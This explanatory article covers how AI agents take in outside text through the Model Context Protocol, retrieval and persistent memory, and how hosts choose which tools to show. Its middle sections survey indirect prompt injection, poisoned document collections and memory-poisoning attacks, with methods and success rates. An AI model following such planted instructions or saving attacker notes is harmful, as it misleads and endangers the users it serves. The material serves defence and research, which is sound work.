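# External tools and data in an AI agent's context: selection, prompt injection and auditing

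## What does an agent see once tools and data sources are connected?

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop and can call outside tools and read what they return. A company might connect one to its calendar, code and customer records, then give it a job that needs all three. Each connection adds text to the model's context from people outside the conversation: the developers who described the tools and anyone whose words the tools fetch. An agent could do little without this text, but the text takes up room in the context, costs money to process, and can carry instructions the user never gave. People who build agents therefore have to choose what the model reads, keep outside text from taking control of the agent, and have a way to check what a connection supplies.

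A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In English, 100 tokens are roughly 75 words; account numbers and structured data use more tokens for the same length of text. The context window is all the text a model can read at one step, and its maximum size in large current models is hundreds of thousands of tokens or more. The model retains nothing between steps, so the program around it has to supply the whole text again each time, with the new material at the end.

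That program is the host, the application that runs the agent, holds its credentials and decides what enters the context. In the agent loop, the host assembles the context and passes it to the model. The model writes either an answer or a tool call, which is a short piece of structured text containing the tool's name and the values to give it. If the model writes a call, the host carries it out, because the model only produces text and has no direct access to a mailbox or a database. The host then adds the result to the end of the context and runs the model again. The loop normally ends when the model writes an answer with no call in it.

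### The Model Context Protocol

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard that replaces most of the separate code developers used to write for each pairing of an application with a tool. David Soria Parra pitched the idea to Justin Spahr-Summers in the summer of 2024, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, released the protocol that November (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, 2026, *Two Years of MCP Builders*). Since December 2025 it has belonged to the Agentic AI Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation.

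Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026), the part of the specification on overall design, has three components. An MCP server is a program that offers tools or data; it can run on the user's own machine or somewhere on the internet. A client is a component inside the host that talks to exactly one server. The host creates a client for each server, enforces the rules on permission and consent, and gathers the text from all of them into one context. (Developers often say "client" when they mean the whole application.)

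One design principle is that a server should have access to neither the whole conversation nor the other servers. Information can still pass between servers through the model, often because the user wants it to. A ticket server cannot read the customer database, for example, but the model receives text from both in the same context window and can include information from one in a call to the other.

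MCP is now very widely used. Soria Parra and Delimarsky count more than 700 million downloads of its software development kits (code libraries for building clients and servers) in the 30 days to 23 November 2026, up from about 90 million in November 2025. More than 4.5 billion of the 5 billion total downloads came in the past year. Automated build systems download the same library repeatedly, so downloads are a poor measure of how many people use it. Traffic is a better measure, and the Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Usage Surged as the Protocol Went Stateless* (2026) reports that ChatGPT users made 98 times as many MCP tool calls in August 2026 as in January, but it doesn't give the number of calls.

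AgentMarketIndex's *MCP servers ranked by measured installs* (2026) counted 78,140 listed servers on 5 December 2026, nearly all from the official registry. Only 24,806 of them named a package whose installs could be measured, so the use of the rest is unknown. Ten listings accounted for about 65% of the measured installs, so a typical user probably connects to a few well-known servers.

### One support request, step by step

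In an invented example, a mail-order bicycle shop has a support agent, and its support application is the host. The host connects to three MCP servers, which provide 12 tools for the ticket system, 8 for the customer database and 10 for email. The token counts below are rough estimates for a setup of this size, and real ones could easily differ by a factor of two or three.

Before the user types anything, the context holds the shop's own instructions, which cover what the agent is for, what tone to take and when to hand a case to a person. Call that 1,500 tokens. Each of the three clients then sends its server a request named `tools/list`, and the server returns its tool definitions. A tool definition consists of a name, a description in plain language and an input format, which lists the values the tool takes and explains each one. The weather tool that serves as an example in Model Context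 Protocol's *Tools* (2026) takes a single value, a city or zip code, and its definition comes to something under 100 tokens. Business tools with many optional fields can run to several hundred. At an average of 200, thirty definitions add 6,000 tokens, so the window holds 7,500 before anyone has asked for anything. (With hundreds of tools the cost gets high enough that many hosts load only some of them.)

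Dana, who works in support, now tells the agent that the customer on ticket 4182 complains of a double charge, and asks it to check this and draft a reply. Her message is 50 tokens long, including her name and the date, which the host adds. The model reads all 7,550 tokens in its context and writes a call to `get_ticket` with the number 4182. The client for the ticket system sends the call to its server as a `tools/call` request. The result contains the ticket's fields, the customer's email with older messages quoted beneath it, and two notes from Dana's colleagues. The host appends the call and the result, which total 1,850 tokens, and runs the model again.

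On this second pass the model calls `list_payments` on the database server with the customer's email address from the ticket. The call returns about 1,200 tokens of structured data, showing two payments of the same amount, 40 seconds apart. On the third pass the model calls `create_draft` on the email server with the finished reply and gets back a line of confirmation. On the fourth it tells Dana that the draft is ready.

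| Moment | What enters the context | Tokens added | Running total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before the user types | The shop's instructions | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| Tool list loaded | 30 tool definitions | 6,000 | 7,500 |
| Dana's request | Her message, name and date | 50 | 7,550 |
| After the first call | The call and the ticket | 1,850 | 9,400 |
| After the second call | The call and the payment records | 1,250 | 10,650 |
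| After the third call | The draft and a confirmation | 350 | 11,000 |

Dana's message makes up less than half a percent of the final 11,000 tokens, while definitions and results from the three servers make up about 82%. Because the host resends everything on every pass, the model reads 38,600 tokens over the four passes to deal with one complaint. Model providers reduce this repeated processing with prompt caching, which stores the processed form of the beginning of a context and reuses it on the next pass, as long as no token in that part has changed.

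The host determines how much of this Dana can follow or stop. Under the Model Context Protocol's rules for tools, a person should always be able to refuse a call, and the application should show a call's inputs before sending them. The specification uses "should" for recommendations and "must" for requirements, so a host that runs all three calls without asking Dana still conforms.

### What the July 2026 revision changed

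The maintainers name each version of MCP by its date. The current one, 2026-07-28, is the fifth, and it mainly changed what clients and servers send each other.

Under the previous version, a client began with a handshake in which both sides stated their protocol version and supported features. The server could then issue a session identifier, which the client attached to every later request. This was awkward for large services that run on many machines. The Agentic AI Foundation explained that operators had to either route each later request back to the same machine or make the session's data available to all of them.

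The revision removed the handshake and the session, according to the Model Context Protocol (2026) release announcement. The request for ticket 4182 now carries the protocol version, the support application's name and the features it supports, so any of the ticket service's machines can answer it without a record of earlier requests. A client can send an optional `server/discover` request first to get information about a server. The tool's name is also in the request's headers, where a company's network gateway can read it without opening the body, which makes calls easier to route and log.

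Clients can also cache tool lists now. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* requires every reply to `tools/list` to include two new fields. `ttlMs` is how long, in milliseconds, the client may treat the list as fresh; in the specification's weather example it is 300,000, or five minutes. `cacheScope` indicates whether shared systems between the client and server may also keep a copy. Servers should also return their tools in the same order every time, which helps with the prompt caching described above. Tool definitions usually sit near the start of the context, so if two of them swapped places, the provider would have to process everything from that point again.

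A server is no longer allowed to vary its tool list between connections or change it because of an earlier request. The list can still depend on the user's permissions (Dana's supervisor might get a refund tool that Dana does not) and change over time, so a host has to compare lists itself to detect an altered definition.

Little of this affects the model. A cached list takes up as many tokens as a fresh one, and the version numbers and feature lists pass between client and server without entering the context. The main exception is servers that have to store something between calls, such as a half-filled shopping basket. Previously, a server could tie the basket to the session, outside the model's context. Now it returns an identifier as ordinary text in a tool result, and the model has to copy that identifier into its next call. The maintainers reported that this works better because the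 model can see the identifier and carry it from one tool to another. However, keeping track of the basket, which software used to handle, now depends on the model copying a string correctly.

The change will take a while to reach every server. The specification now guarantees at least twelve months between deprecating a feature and removing it. The Model Context Protocol maintainers have set the next revision for 30 March 2027, with two revisions a year after that.

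### Who writes the text, and who sees it

Tool definitions and results make up most of what a connection adds, but servers can supply several other kinds of text. MCP doesn't require a particular user interface, so the last column of this table gives common practice, though hosts differ.

| Text | Who writes it | When it enters | Does the user normally see it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tool names and descriptions | The server's developer | With the tool list | The name, often; the full description, seldom |
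| Input-format descriptions | The server's developer | With the tool list | Rarely |
| Tool results | The server assembles them; the words inside can be anyone's | After a call | Often only a notice that the tool ran, with the text behind a click |
| Error messages | The server's developer, or a system behind the server | After a failed call | Rarely |
| Resources (files and other data) | Whoever wrote the file or record | When the user picks one or the host adds it | The name, if the user picked it |
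| Prompt templates | The server's developer | When the user picks one | The command's name; the full text in some hosts |
| Skills (written guidance) | The server's developer | When the model needs one | Rarely |

Some of this text is meant to steer the model, and the specification encourages developers to write it for that purpose. If a shopping basket expires after a day, the developer should put that in the tool's description so that the model can take it into account. Error messages also steer the model. If the model in the bicycle shop had asked for payments with a date in the wrong format, the database server would have returned a result with an error flag and a sentence on what to fix. Hosts should pass such messages to the model so that it can try again. If the request itself is faulty, for example because it names a tool that does not exist, the host may decide whether to pass the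 message on. A model that ignored all advice from a server's developer would use the tools badly, which is part of what makes the security problem hard.

Tool results can contain text from the widest range of authors. In the example, the ticket server's developer chose the result's format, but the customer wrote the email inside it, and anyone might have written the older messages quoted underneath. A result can also contain images, audio, links to resources, or whole resources.

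A resource is a file, a database layout or other data that a server offers under an address. The model calls tools, but the host decides how resources enter the context. Under Model Context Protocol's *Resources* (2026), the host may let the user choose resources from a list or include them automatically by its own rule. A server can label a resource as meant for the user, the model or both, and can rate its importance from 0 to 1, but these are hints that the host may ignore.

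Prompt templates are ready-made requests that a server supplies, such as a request to review a piece of code. Under the Model Context Protocol (2025) specification of November 2025, the user chooses the template, for example by typing a slash and a command name. In the Model Context Protocol (2026) example, the server returns the finished text as a message in the user's role, so the model receives the server developer's words labelled as the user's. The user chose the template but may not have read the text.

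Skills are the newest addition. Anthropic's *MCP servers can now ship skills, run tasks, and more with Claude* (2026) announced on 24 November that a server can supply written guidance alongside its tools, ranging from general good practice to a step-by-step procedure for one company. Claude loads a skill only when a task needs it. Skills update with the server and users don't install them separately, which is convenient but removes an obvious occasion to read them.

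Even a user who read every description on the first day might not know what the model reads a month later. The US National Security Agency's guidance paper *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (May 2026) warns that a server the user has already approved can often change what it does or what data it reaches without new approval, and that users often do not find out.

In the bicycle shop, anyone with an email account can write to the support address, and their message will end up in the same context window as Dana's request. *Indirect prompt injection* is an attack in which someone hides instructions in such outside content and the model follows them as if they came from the user. The NSA analysts' examples include instructions in tool descriptions as well as in tool outputs, so the attacker may be the developer of a server or a stranger whose text the server passes along.

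## How do connections differ from retrieved documents and persistent memory?

Dana's agent might also read the bicycle shop's help pages or a note it saved last week. That text enters the same context window as the ticket and the payment records, and attackers can tamper with it too. But help pages, saved notes and tool results have different authors, and a planted sentence lasts for a different length of time in each, so a defence that works for one may do little for another.

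### How retrieval works

Retrieval is a search through a prepared document collection, after which the host inserts the best passages into the context. Developers usually call this retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Suppose the shop has 400 pages of policies and repair guides, too many to load for every request, and Dana asks whether a customer can return an electric bike battery by post.

1. Well before Dana asks, a program splits the pages into passages of perhaps 100 words. An embedding model converts each passage into a vector, which is a long list of numbers. Passages with similar meanings get similar vectors.
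2. When the question comes in, an embedding model converts it into a vector as well.
3. A program called the retriever scores every passage against the question and keeps the *k* best, often five or ten. Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, write the score of a passage T for a question Q as Sim(f_Q(Q), f_T(T)). Here f_Q and f_T are the embedding models for questions and passages, and Sim measures how close two vectors are.
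4. The host puts the chosen passages next to the question, and the model answers with their help.

Many systems add a keyword search or a reranker, a second model that compares the best candidates with the question more carefully and reorders them.

### How persistent memory works

Persistent memory consists of notes that an agent stores in one session and reads in later ones. Suppose Dana mentions on Monday that refunds above €200 need her supervisor's approval. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents*, a survey by Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), divides what happens next into three steps.

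1. *Formation.* The system picks out what may be useful later. In some products the model does this itself, by calling a memory tool during its work. In others a separate program, the memory manager, reads the session and extracts facts from it.
2. *Evolution.* The system fits the new note in with the old ones. It may merge duplicates, settle contradictions or drop notes that seem useless.
3. *Loading* (the survey calls this retrieval too). On Thursday Dana opens a new session with an empty context. The host loads either all the notes or those that a search finds relevant, and the agent asks for the supervisor's approval before Dana has brought it up.

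*Chain-of-Memory* (2026) contrasts most retrieval systems, which work on static data, with memory stores, which grow out of the agent's own actions and their results. Many memory systems also rewrite what they save, so a note can look like the user's own wish even if it began as a line in a stranger's email.

### The three sources compared

| | Retrieved documents | Persistent memory | Connection |
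| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who wrote the text? | The authors of the collection, sometimes including the public | The model or a memory manager, based on anything it read | The server's developer; inside tool results, possibly anyone |
| Who or what selects it? | A search program, by closeness to the question | The model or manager chooses what to save; a search or fixed rule chooses what to load | The host chooses the definitions; the model chooses the calls; the server chooses what to return |
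| When does it enter? | Usually just before the model answers | At the start of a later session, or when a search matches | Definitions before the first call; results after each call |
| How long does it stay? | In the context for the session; in the collection until someone removes it | Across sessions, until a person or the system deletes it | In the context for the session; the source stays outside the host |
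| Can it change after review? | When someone updates the collection | In any session that writes to memory | At any call |
| Does it come with the power to act? | No | No, apart from changing the notes | Usually, because it supplies tools |

The last row needs two qualifications. A help page cannot issue a refund, but a false sentence in it can lead the agent to issue one with a tool from another source. A connection that offers only files to read adds no new actions.

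### Where the lines blur

Developers often give agents retrieval as a tool. Korn (2026), in *Architecture Matters*, built an agent with one tool that searches a collection and returns ten passages, and another that fetches a single document. The agent decides when to search and can rephrase its query. If the search tool runs on another company's MCP server, the passages are tool results, and the shop doesn't control what the collection contains.

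Memory can also work like a connection. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) describes agents that look up or store a memory as an explicit action, much like any other tool call. If a shop rents its memory service from an outside provider, that service is both persistent memory and a live connection.

The most important overlap for security occurs when an agent saves a tool result as a memory. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an email that falsely states that the user wants outgoing invoices forwarded to a certain address. An agent without memory might leak one invoice, but an agent that saves the statement as a preference might forward every later invoice, long after the email has left its context.

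### Poisoned document collections

*Poisoning* means planting text in a collection or a memory so that a model reads it later. The planted text can be an instruction, but in much of the research on retrieval it is a false statement that the model then repeats.

The best-known early result, from Zou and colleagues, is now mainly of historical interest. They chose 100 questions for each collection, picked a wrong answer to each, and added five short passages per question to support it. A system running Google's PaLM 2 gave the chosen wrong answer 97% of the time with a collection of 2.7 million Wikipedia passages, and 99% and 91% of the time with two other collections. The attacker had to know the question in advance and be able to add text to the collection, for instance by editing Wikipedia, but did not need access to the retriever, the model or the rest of the collection.

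This test favored the attacker. The retriever returned five passages and the attacker had planted five, so the model often read only planted passages. Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, objected that the method works only when most of the retrieved passages are poisoned rather than correct. They developed an attack that needs just one poisoned passage, which describes the correct answer as out of date.

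Korn tried the single-passage attack on four systems that all ran the same model, GPT-5-mini. The test used 921 questions for which the retriever's top ten included a passage with the right answer, so the model had to choose between conflicting sources. In the simplest design, where the model reads ten passages once and answers, the attack succeeded on 81.9% of the questions that the system normally got right. That fell to 24.4% in a design where the model uses code to go through a much larger body of text on the topic. Both systems answered about 92% of questions correctly without an attack, so the improvement didn't cost accuracy. Korn did not adapt the planted passages to any of the designs, though, and an attacker who did so might get further. A third design, in which ten copies of the model debate one passage each, gave no answer to 41.4% of the questions even when nobody had tampered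 with the collection. (Korn thinks differences from the original version of that design may be partly to blame.)

Ordinary search engineering also hinders attackers. *When Poison Fails After Retrieval* (2026) reports that existing attacks get much weaker when the system splits documents into passages and reranks them, as many real systems do. It also presents a new attack that accounts for both steps and works better than the old ones. In *Semantic Chameleon*, Thornton (2026) ran 50 attacks tuned to fool vector search. Adding keyword search cut their success rate from 38% to zero, but when the attacker tuned the text for both kinds of search, the rate was 20% to 44%. I would therefore treat these measures as useful, but less so once attackers know about them.

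### Poisoned memories

Work on memory began with a powerful attacker. Chen, Xiang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentPoison*, assumed someone who could write directly to part of an agent's memory or document collection, and their attack took effect only if the user's later request contained a particular trigger phrase. With poisoned entries making up less than 0.1% of the store, the agents loaded one in 82% of attempts and carried out the attacker's goal in 63%. (The abstract gives an average success rate above 80%, which is closer to the loading figure.)

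*Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) shows that an attacker doesn't need write access to an agent's memory. The paper's attack, MINJA, requires only an ordinary user account on an agent whose users all share one memory. Such an agent saves past requests along with its own reasoning and uses them as examples. The attacker sends requests that lead the agent to record a false link, such as that one patient's data is now stored under another patient's name. When someone later asks about the first patient, the agent finds the record and fetches the other patient's data. In tests on agents for hospital records, shopping and general questions, running on GPT-4 and GPT-4o, 98.2% of attempts to plant a record succeeded, and 76.8% of later test requests produced the error the attacker intended.

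The memories in these tests were nearly empty at the start, which probably helped the attack. When Dong and colleagues raised the number of harmless requests from 25 to 100, the attack's success rate on one set of hospital records fell from 68.9% to 31.1%. It stayed above 80% on another hospital set and on the shopping agent, so a fuller memory gives uneven protection. Giving each user a separate memory would block the attack unless the attacker took over someone's account.

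Research in 2026 turned to agents with a private memory. *What If Prompt Injection Never Left?* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 486 cases on five models. The agent received the attacker's text in one session and could save something from it. The researchers then deleted the conversation, kept the stored notes and files, and made an ordinary request in a new session. The attack worked from start to finish in 41.9% of attempts, although the attacker could not access the agent's memory directly. But the planted text reached the agent as a request, so the figure is weaker evidence about text that an agent merely comes across in an email.

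*Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) tested that harder case. The attacker controls one outside document, such as a web page or a shared file, and wants the assistant to save a false note about the user. The two teams' results are easiest to compare at each stage the note has to get through.

In Xie and colleagues' tests, the agents saved the planted text 77.4% of the time. Pulipaka and colleagues found large differences between models when the agents had only a document to work through. When the model managed its own memory, GPT-5.5 saved 99.8% of false notes about things like the user's preferences and beliefs, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 saved 64.2%. For notes meant to change how an agent uses its tools, GPT-5.5 saved 91.5% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 saved 6.5%. Saving was less common for both models when a separate memory manager did it. Both models have since been superseded.

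Xie and colleagues found that notes in files the host always loads reached the model every time, while only about half of the notes that depended on a search did. When Pulipaka and colleagues had a separate model choose which notes to load, it picked the false note for 90% to 98% of later requests on a related topic and 3% to 18% of those on unrelated topics.

In tests by Pulipaka and colleagues, models acted on a false note about tool use in 60% to 89% of cases once the note was in the context of a related task. In Xie and colleagues' tests, the overall success rate depended on the attacker's aim: 73.6% for false facts, 35.5% for changed actions and 6.8% for changed preferences. They attribute the low rate for preferences to the agent's existing criteria for making a choice, which a planted preference has to override.

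Combining the stages for related requests, Pulipaka and colleagues estimate that the attack succeeds 41% to 74% of the time when it targets the assistant's conversation and 3% to 66% when it targets its actions, depending on the model. They also tried some of their successful attacks by hand on the public websites of ChatGPT and Claude, and each saved the false note in 24 of 25 cases. Because they chose attacks that had already worked, these tests show that the problem exists in real products but not how common it is. Constantin (2026) reported in *AI agent security* that poisoned memory was also one of the routes in four attacks on agents that research teams published in July 2026.

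A user may not notice that an agent is following an attacker's rule saved in its memory. In an example from *MemHarmBench* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2026), an imported note tells an agent to name a different company as the recipient in future expense summaries. Someone removes the note, but the agent later writes a complete, tidy summary with the wrong recipient. Across four combinations of agent and model, saved rules from outside content redirected 59% to 76% of the later decisions they targeted. On average, in 56% of cases the agent followed the attacker's rule, finished the user's task and behaved normally throughout. These percentages cover only cases in which the agent had already saved the rule, and the first task explicitly asked it to adopt a working convention. They therefore do not measure how often an attack would succeed from the beginning.

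Yang and colleagues tested how long the effect lasts by adding one poisoned tool result to the first task in a sequence and then letting the agent continue with ordinary tasks. The attacker controlled only that result. They ran the test with five memory systems. With OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, the agent carried out the attacker's goal at least once in a later session in 15% to 46% of sequences, depending on the memory system. After the researchers tuned the planted text to each system, the range was 30% to 71%.

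A memory already full of ordinary conversation weakened the attack, because the poisoned note was competing with more entries. With around 50 earlier sessions in memory and tasks from several areas of work, the attack had no later effect on one system, Letta. On another, Memora, it still worked at least once in 45% of sequences.

### What this means for defence

The main security advantage of a prepared collection is that the shop can screen its help pages before the agent reads them. Screening works best when few people can edit the collection and it seldom changes. If the shop adds resolved tickets every night, customers are writing part of the collection, and earlier checks don't cover the new text. Public sources have the same problem. Zou and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could get malicious edits into 6.5% of Wikipedia's documents.

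Screening can also miss a false passage that reads like any other encyclopedia entry, or throw out good documents along with bad ones. *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning* (Sung, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested a filter based on how much a document's wording overlaps with a query. The filter could remove planted documents that contained the whole query, but it risked making ordinary searches much worse, because useful documents also tend to share words with the query.

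A memory is usually small enough for a person to read, and deleting a bad note should stop it from doing further harm. But bad notes can be hard to recognise. "Send expense reports to this address" could be a legitimate instruction, and only a record of its source would show otherwise. Automatic checks have done poorly at this. Xie and colleagues tested four open-source prompt injection detectors, which caught between 0% and 14.8% of the attacks when the text first arrived and between 0.4% and 36.2% when it came back from memory. Dong and colleagues asked GPT-4o to flag any request that might be risky. It flagged 34 of 50 harmless requests to one hospital agent and missed 61 of 90 malicious requests to the question-answering agent.

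Warnings in the model's instructions can help more. Pulipaka and colleagues used an automated search to find wording that told the assistant not to save notes planted in outside content. This cut the rate at which six models saved false notes about the user to between 0% and 6.2%. But when the attackers adapted, the rate for one model, Kimi-K2.6, rose from 6.2% to 64.6%.

Deleting the original note may not be enough either, because an agent that acts on a poisoned note produces a new session record, and the memory system can save the same instruction again from there. In Yang and colleagues' tests, among later tasks that loaded poisoned text, 18% to 40% loaded at least one such copy when the text was untuned, and 37% to 63% did when it was tuned. The copies can be paraphrases, so a search for the original wording might not find them. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (Lin,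 Hao and colleagues, 2026) therefore includes visible origins, the ability to roll a memory back to an earlier state, and proof that deletion worked among its requirements for memory systems. These measures would not undo actions the agent has already taken, such as sending an invoice.

Checking a live connection before use covers only the text that the server returned during the check. The next call can return a new email, and the server's developer can change a tool definition after the user has approved it. Some connections change much less. A unit converter that runs on the user's own machine at a fixed version, or a server for an archive that nobody edits, is about as easy to review as a document collection. Removing a connection is simpler than cleaning a memory because the host can stop all new text from a server by disconnecting it, although anything the agent already saved from that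 server will still be in its notes.

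## How are the tools shown to the model chosen?

When a host connects to a server, it receives the server's whole tool list, and the simplest policy is to show the model all of it. That works for the bicycle shop, whose 30 definitions take up about 6,000 tokens. A company with twenty servers would use far more tokens, and its agent might also pick the wrong tool more often. Many hosts therefore show the model only some of the tools, at the risk of leaving out one that the task needs.

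### The cost of showing everything

Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform*, a post from November 2025, gives token counts for five common servers. One is for GitHub, which hosts code, one is for Slack, a workplace chat service, and the other three are for services that monitor software and its logs.

| Server | Tools | Tokens for definitions | Tokens per tool |
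| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GitHub | 35 | 26,000 | 740 |
| Slack | 11 | 21,000 | 1,900 |
| Sentry | 5 | 3,000 | 600 |
| Grafana | 5 | 3,000 | 600 |
| Splunk | 2 | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| All five | 58 | 55,000 | 950 |

A server for Jira, which tracks tasks and software bugs, adds about 17,000 more tokens. The largest total Anthropic had seen in its own work was 134,000.

The number of tools is a poor guide to how many tokens they take up. Atlassian's *MCP Compression* reports that GitHub's server has 94 tools but uses only 17,600 tokens, or about 190 per tool. In *Tool Recommendation for Multi-Step Agents*, Partee, Stevens and colleagues (2026) describe the catalogue of their employer, Arcade, which runs tool calls for business agents. Its roughly 8,200 tools average just over 210 tokens each.

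Suppose the bicycle shop connects all five servers in the table to its support agent. Dana's question about the double charge needs none of them, but the model still reads 55,000 extra tokens of tool definitions on each of its four passes, or 220,000 in total. Without these servers, the whole job took 38,600 tokens. Partee and colleagues give list prices for GPT-5.6 Luna of $0.20 per million new input tokens and $0.02 per million cached ones. At those prices, the unused definitions add 4.4 cents without caching and 1.4 cents with it, which is still about five times the cost of all the other input. Caching also doesn't free any space, so the definitions would still fill more than a quarter of a 200,000-token window.

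An October 2025 post from CNCF, a foundation for open-source infrastructure software, reports similar waste in a coding assistant with 114 tools from three servers. Asking it to list ten recent GitHub issues used 102,000 tokens, and typing "hello" used more than 46,000. A request with one tool call takes at least two passes through the model, so roughly 92,000 of the 102,000 tokens were probably the same opening text processed twice.

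### Long lists and similar names

The harm a long list does to the model's choice is harder to measure. In *How Many Tools Should an LLM Agent See?*, Repantis, Gawde and colleagues (2026) pooled 370 functions and used a keyword search to rank them for each of 120 requests. They then gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 the top of the ranking and made it pick exactly one tool. When every list had five tools, the model chose the right one 87.1% of the time, counting only lists that included it. With shorter lists, averaging 2.2 tools, the figure was 93.1%. The gap was wider on the 23 requests where the search had ranked the right tool second to fifth, at 60.9% with five tools and 76.8% with the shorter lists.

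Part of that gap may come from the method. A short list includes the right tool mostly when the search ranked it near the top, so the two percentages cover different sets of requests. Some functions are also near-duplicates, such as `calc_area_triangle` and `calculate_triangle_area`, so a choice counted as wrong might have worked. Overall, the five-tool lists did slightly better (73.3% against 71.7%) because they left out the right tool less often.

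Similar tools are common. Researchers launched and inspected 1,470 MCP servers for Microsoft Research's *Tool-space interference in the MCP era* (September 2025). Most servers had four tools or fewer, but the largest had 256. The researchers found 775 tools with clashing names, and 32 servers had a tool called `search`. Some hosts, such as Claude Code, add a prefix to each tool's name to prevent clashes, but this does not help a model decide between `web_search`, `search_web` and `ai_web_search`.

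Microsoft Research uses the term *tool-space interference* for cases where tools that work well alone make an agent less effective when combined. For example, a coding agent may be able to reach GitHub through a web browser, the command line or an MCP server. It has to choose among the three each time, and if it switches to another version of the code in the browser, the command line stays on the old one.

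Model providers recommend short tool lists but differ on how short. According to Microsoft Research, OpenAI allowed developers up to 128 tools but suggested fewer than 20. According to *Tool search tool*, Anthropic's current documentation for a feature that Claude Fable 5.2 supports, Claude starts to choose tools less accurately when it has 30 to 50 of them.

### How tool search works

With *tool search*, also called progressive discovery, the host loads a tool's definition only when the model looks for it. The Model Context Protocol documentation describes three layers, called catalogue, inspect and execute. Suppose the shop now has 300 tools, and Dana asks the agent to refund the second payment. The host has already fetched every server's tool list, but it keeps the definitions in its own index and shows the model only a few small tools for searching.

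1. *Catalogue.* The model calls the search tool with a phrase such as "refund a payment". It gets back a few tool names, each with a one-line description.
2. *Inspect.* The model picks `refund_payment` and asks for its full definition, including the input format.
3. *Execute.* The model writes the call, and the host passes it to the right server as usual.

Anthropic's version merges the first two steps and puts the full definitions of the matching tools into the context. The MCP documentation suggests switching to tool search once tool definitions take up more than a set share of the context window, for example 1% to 5% (2,000 to 10,000 tokens in a 200,000-token window).

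Hosts can run the search itself in several ways:

| Method | How it finds tools | Main advantage | Main drawback |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Keyword | Looks for the query's words in names and descriptions; BM25, a common formula, gives rare words more weight | Fast and cheap | Misses synonyms |
| Embedding | Compares vectors for the query and each description | Can match different words with similar meanings | A close match may still be the wrong tool |
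| Second model | A smaller model chooses from the catalogue | Usually very accurate, according to the MCP documentation | Can cost more than the other methods |
| Hybrid | Combines keyword and embedding rankings, sometimes with a reranker | One method can find what the other misses | More parts to build and run |

Keyword search depends heavily on how developers name their tools. In one of the collections that Repantis and colleagues used, questions about time dilation called for a tool named `reflect_notes`. Keyword search ranked the right tool first for 33% of requests in that collection, and embedding search for 60%. On the 370 functions, which had more descriptive names, keyword search reached 60% and embedding search 73%.

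Anthropic's November 2025 post compares a setup of more than 50 tools with and without tool search. Loading every definition put about 77,000 tokens in the context before any work began. With search, the total was about 8,700, including the three to five tools the task needed. In Anthropic's internal tests on large tool libraries, search raised accuracy from 49% to 74% for Claude Opus 4 and from 79.5% to 88.1% for Claude Opus 4.5, both of which are now well behind the best models. The newer of the two gained much less, perhaps because it already handled long tool lists better.

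### When search misses the right tool

Two companies tested Anthropic's search and got much worse results. Arcade tried 25 everyday requests, such as sending an email to a colleague, on a catalogue of about 4,000 tools. The right tool appeared in the results for 14 requests when Claude searched by text pattern and for 16 when it used BM25. In Stacklok's test, which used Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic's search found the right tool 48% of the time, and the model selected it in 34% of cases. With Stacklok's own hybrid search, the figures were 98% and 94%. Both companies sell competing products, and Arcade's sample was small, so the exact figures are somewhat uncertain.

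Results have been better in tests on smaller catalogues. In *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), agents used a simple keyword search over 511 tools. The three strongest models found 87% to 88% of the tools in a reference solution, while a weaker one, GLM 4.6V, found 70%. *Semantic Tool Discovery for Large Language Models* (2026) reports a 97.1% hit rate for an embedding search that showed the model three of 121 tools.

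Requests that need several tools are much harder. To edit an entry in a task tracker, for example, an agent may first need another tool to find the entry's identifier. *Completeness and Cost of Retrieval Structures for Multi-Tool Requests in LLM Agents* (Zhang, 2026) measured how often a search returns every tool a request needs. On one large benchmark, five search methods put the right tool in the top ten for 58% to 67% of requests that needed a single tool, but found the complete set for only 8% to 17% of requests that needed four or more.

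Zhang also compared search methods on 345 requests for everyday apps, with 456 functions to choose from and 16 places on the list. Methods that had no training on those apps and made at most one model call found the complete set for fewer than 10% of requests. Two methods did better:

- A search model trained on 90 labelled requests from the same apps found the complete set 33% of the time.
- A language model that worked its way through the catalogue by category reached 30%. It typically needed 31 model calls and about five minutes per request. It usually found the function the request named but often missed the ones that supplied its inputs.

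An agent nearly always failed when its list of tools was incomplete. For each of 60 tasks, Zhang gave an agent the 16 tools that the trained model retrieved. The agent completed all 21 tasks for which the list included every tool needed, but only 2 of the other 39. When Zhang supplied the correct tools for those 39, the agent completed 26, so most of the failures came from the search rather than the difficulty of the tasks.

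This agent had to work with one fixed list, but a real agent can usually search again. In tests by Partee and colleagues, Arcade's hybrid search returned every required tool on the first attempt in 304 of 327 sessions. Most misses occurred because the agent hadn't asked for something it needed, and only one was a ranking error. However, the search covered only 100 tools in these sessions. On a public benchmark with 44,453 tools, the same system put every needed tool in the top ten for 45.2% of requests, compared with 28.8% for BM25.

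Having the model plan first can improve tool searches for complex requests. In *Plan or Retrieve First?*, an Apple study, Zhang, Surana and colleagues (2026) asked Gemini 2.5 Flash to invent descriptions of useful tools, then searched 46,984 real functions for the closest matches. For requests that involved several related tools, the top five results included 19% of the needed functions, compared with 14% when the search used the request itself. Planning first did worse on single-tool requests (29% against 37%), partly because the invented descriptions left out product names that the user had mentioned. It also roughly doubled the cost.

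When the search found nothing useful, the Apple team's model still planned to use wrong tools about 70% of the time. The similarity scores didn't help detect these failed searches, because right and wrong matches scored almost the same.

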